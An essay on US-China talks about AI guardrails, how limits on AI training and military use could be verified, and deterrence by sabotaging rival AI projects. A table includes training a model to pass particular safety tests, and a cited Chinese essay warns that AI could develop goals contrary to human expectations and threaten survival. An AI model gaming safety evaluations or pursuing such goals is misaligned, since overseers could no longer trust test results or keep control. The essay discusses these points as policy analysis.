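In November 2024 President Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included the point in their accounts of the meeting. The promise is hard to check because neither government can look inside the other's command system. Even so, it is fairly easy to keep, since neither leader wants a machine to start a nuclear war on his behalf.

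The Trump administration's talks with China have produced little agreed text. The agenda in Beijing in May 2026 included AI guardrails and sales of Nvidia's H200 chips, but The Next Web considered Trump's account more a procedural signal than a substantive announcement on AI policy. When Xi visited the White House in September, he urged safeguards and Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the White House then announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November. A week later Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety and announced a voluntary accord among the leaders of six American technology companies, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

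At a press conference after the Shenzhen meeting in November, Trump said that he and Xi "agree that we're going to do some joint guardrails" (quoted in jacquesthibs, 2026, *Trump on superintelligence*). The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, gave more detail, which AsiaOne quotes in two versions. One says humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, while the other says they should be involved before either side launches a "major military operation". An AI system that picked a single truck to destroy on its own would break the first rule but probably not the second.

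China's official record, published in the Chinese Embassy in Sierra Leone's *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), mentions neither guardrails nor military AI. Xi proposes that the two countries prevent AI's security risks and "ensure that AI is always under human control", but the sentence listing what the two sides agreed leaves AI out. The White House said in September that both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, but in the Chinese record only Trump uses the term.

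Bessent may have described the conversation accurately, since a short official record can leave a lot out. But if an American commander let an AI system launch an attack tomorrow, Chinese officials could not point to a published text that he had violated. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the understanding will work. KPBS, in *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), also reports that Trump achieved little. So far the talks give a Hobbesian some evidence that the two sides are willing to restrain themselves, but very little assurance that either will.

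An essay in *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, is more encouraging evidence about what the two sides fear. Published on 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, it warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals contrary to human expectations and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment calls it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The journal is mainly for party members, so the essay is less likely than an English-language foreign ministry statement to be a message to Washington.

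The essay is still weak evidence of policy. As jacquesthibs points out, it doesn't call for slowing down, and some readers may take it as the journal's own view. Chinese laboratories also seem to be moving towards what the essay warns about. Zhipu, one of China's leading AI companies, wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls self-improving AI "a very plain idea".

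### What inspectors would have to see

Two governments with the same fear would still have to check each other. How hard that is depends on the limit they choose.

| Limit | What outsiders would have to observe | How a cheat might hide a breach |
|---|---|---|
| No training run above a fixed size | Where the advanced chips are and what they are computing | Spread the work over small sites, or use smuggled or rented chips |
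| No use of a new model to improve its successor for 60 days | How a company's staff and AI agents use the model | Call the work testing or maintenance |
| Safety tests before release | The tests and their results | Train the model to pass those particular tests |
| A human approves every major military operation | Command software, orders and exercises | Have an officer approve whatever the machine proposes |
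| Prompt warning of dangerous accidents | Harm that spreads beyond the company or country responsible | Say nothing if the harm stays at home |

Training runs leave the most physical traces, because they need many chips and a lot of electricity. Suppose a treaty caps them at 10²⁶ operations. An Nvidia H100 chip performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training, so reaching the cap takes about 2.9 million chip-days. A hundred thousand chips could do it in a month, but they would draw about 140 megawatts, as much as a small city. Ten thousand chips would need nearly ten months and about 14 megawatts, which is no more than some factories use. A cheat can therefore hide a run by using fewer chips for longer. Inspectors would need to track the chips themselves, since satellites might overlook the smaller site.

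In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposes a way to check how AI chips are being used. Each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model it was training, and the developer would keep a record of the data and settings. Inspectors would then repeat small parts of the training to check whether the recorded data and settings produced those snapshots. They would also trace chips from the factory, so that nobody could keep a large number outside the system. This tracing would be easier because only a few factories make the most advanced chips.

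This would not catch everything. If better methods halved the computing power needed for a given ability every year, a cap set today would in three years permit systems as capable as those that now need eight times the cap. The parties would have to keep lowering the cap and agree each time on how far. Inspectors might also learn secrets, so each government would want a way for them to confirm compliance without copying the model or finding out what the army uses it for.

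Much of the technology for verifying potential agreements still has to be built. RAND, an American research institute with close ties to the Pentagon, recommends building it in a strategy for securing geopolitical advantage on the way to superintelligence. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, summarises the strategy as keeping America's options open. A government can see the point of that investment even if it doesn't trust China or want an agreement yet.

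### The threat of sabotage

A state that does not trust inspectors might prefer threats. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang 2025) describes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one state tried to gain AI dominance, its rivals would sabotage the project. They could begin with spying and covert cyberattacks that spoil training runs, and go as far as bombing data centres. Knowing this, no state should expect such a bid to succeed.

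Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the leading AI powers are already in this position. To make it more stable, they want states to make clear how they would escalate, build data centres away from cities and let rivals see enough to tell ordinary AI services from a bid for dominance. The idea should appeal to realists because it needs neither trust nor a common government. In the repeated game, it lowers the chance that a state will win through a secret breach.

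But nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack that everybody can see, whereas a saboteur has to act before its rival succeeds, based on a forecast of what the rival's project will become. In *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work*, Peter Wildeford (2025) doubts that states could see each other's progress clearly enough, or be confident that sabotage would stop it. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, Jason Ross Arnold (2025) warns that intelligence agencies could miss a real breakthrough or mistake harmless work for one.

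Most alarms could be false even with good spies. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance in any year that a rival is making a real bid for dominance. Suppose also that a state's intelligence agencies would detect a real bid 80 per cent of the time, but would raise a false alarm in 10 per cent of the years without one. Only about one alarm in seven would be genuine, so a state that attacked at every alarm would usually attack a rival that was not making a bid for dominance.

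Defenders of the idea can say that a mistaken cyberattack might waste only a month of training, which is far better than a war. That is true if the victim sees it the same way. But the limited damage also weakens the threat, because a company with backup copies could restart elsewhere. Bombing would delay it longer, but Rendall and colleagues doubt that a state would bomb a nuclear power over what looks like research.

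The threat of sabotage also depends on much of the same information as a treaty. A government that can't tell whether its rival is making a bid for dominance doesn't know when to sabotage it. So deterrence by sabotage is better understood as a possible way to enforce a limit than as a substitute for verification. It would also leave each state to judge disputes in which it has a stake.

### Whether a treaty would bind America more

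Dodge and Hochberg expect an AI treaty to restrain the United States more than China, because they think only American companies would have to obey it in practice. They cite German rearmament after the Versailles Treaty and Soviet cheating during the Cold War. They add that arms control kept the United States from learning about the weapons it covered, while an adversary that ignored the rules went on learning.

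Journalists, courts and employees would probably expose an American breach sooner than a Chinese one, and the Soviet biological weapons programme shows how long a closed state can hide a crime. An agreement that relied on each government to police its own companies would therefore favour China.

Their historical evidence is less convincing. By their own account, other governments knew that Germany was violating the Versailles Treaty but lacked the will to respond. That is a reason to decide how to respond to violations before signing a treaty, but it doesn't show that verification fails. They also say that the Soviet Union had an extremely poor record of compliance, but they leave out the missiles it destroyed under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty.

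Their alternative also needs much of the information they think nobody can get. They argue that inspectors could not monitor computing time. (They disclose that the AI model Claude largely wrote this part of their article, which doesn't affect the argument's merit.) Instead of a treaty, they want strict controls on chips, rented computing and even "the chips already in the wild". A government that could find those chips to deny them to China could also count them under an agreement. If smuggling makes counting hopeless, as their examples of diverted servers might suggest, it undermines export controls just as much.

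It isn't clear that China wants the treaty Dodge and Hochberg fear. Rapley (2026), in *America and China are stuck in different AI races*, reports that Chinese authorities think America is welcome to slow its own laboratories, but do not intend to slow their own progress. He thinks America is running a sprint to superintelligence while China runs a marathon. If he is right, the main obstacle to a limit on speed is that Beijing isn't interested in one, and better verification would not change that.

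Chinese officials have their own reasons to doubt an American promise. The United States left the missile-defence treaty in 2002 when it wanted to build defences that the treaty forbade, and a president can reverse a predecessor's AI policy in a day. The United States left that treaty openly and legally, which is very different from cheating, but a similar exit from an AI agreement would still hurt a state that had given up its own projects in return. China might reasonably ask for a long notice period before either side could leave.

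### Duties under partial assurance

A state can be more confident that rivals will observe some limits than others, so its Hobbesian obligation to observe them should vary too. It can't justify hiding an accident that threatens its neighbours by pointing out that secret training runs are hard to detect. Warning the neighbours would not endanger its survival, even if they never warned it in return. A state should also keep humans in control of nuclear weapons without waiting for proof that its rival does the same, because copying a reckless rival would make its own people less safe.

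When a limit requires a state to give up an advantage, the duty to keep it depends on whether inspectors would detect a breach early enough for the honest side to catch up. If they would not, a Hobbesian state need not keep the limit alone, but it should help develop ways to detect breaches sooner. A government that refused to fund that work or to admit any inspectors would be partly responsible for the uncertainty it was using as an excuse.

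Cosmopolitans would ask for more. Because they count foreigners' lives, they would expect a state to accept some risk to itself to spare other people a much larger one. How much risk they could reasonably ask it to accept would depend on how likely the rival was to cheat, so better verification helps their case too.

An amoral realist will answer that none of this creates a duty. On her view, repeated play shows only that restraint can serve a state's interests, and a state may drop any limit that no longer does. She can say this consistently, but she can no longer rely on Hobbes. If a state found a safe and undetectable way to cheat a partner that was keeping its word, she would have no objection, but Hobbes would say the state was still bound because its partner had given it no new cause for fear.

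States that have little trust in each other can start with limits that would leave them little worse off if the other side cheated. For example, the United States and China could notify each other of their largest training runs and let a few foreign inspectors visit one data centre in each country. A false notice would do limited harm, and a year of accurate ones would be some evidence in favour of a larger step. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, according to AsiaOne. If Washington made this offer there and Beijing refused, Washington would have a much stronger claim that it lacked assurance than if it had never made the offer.
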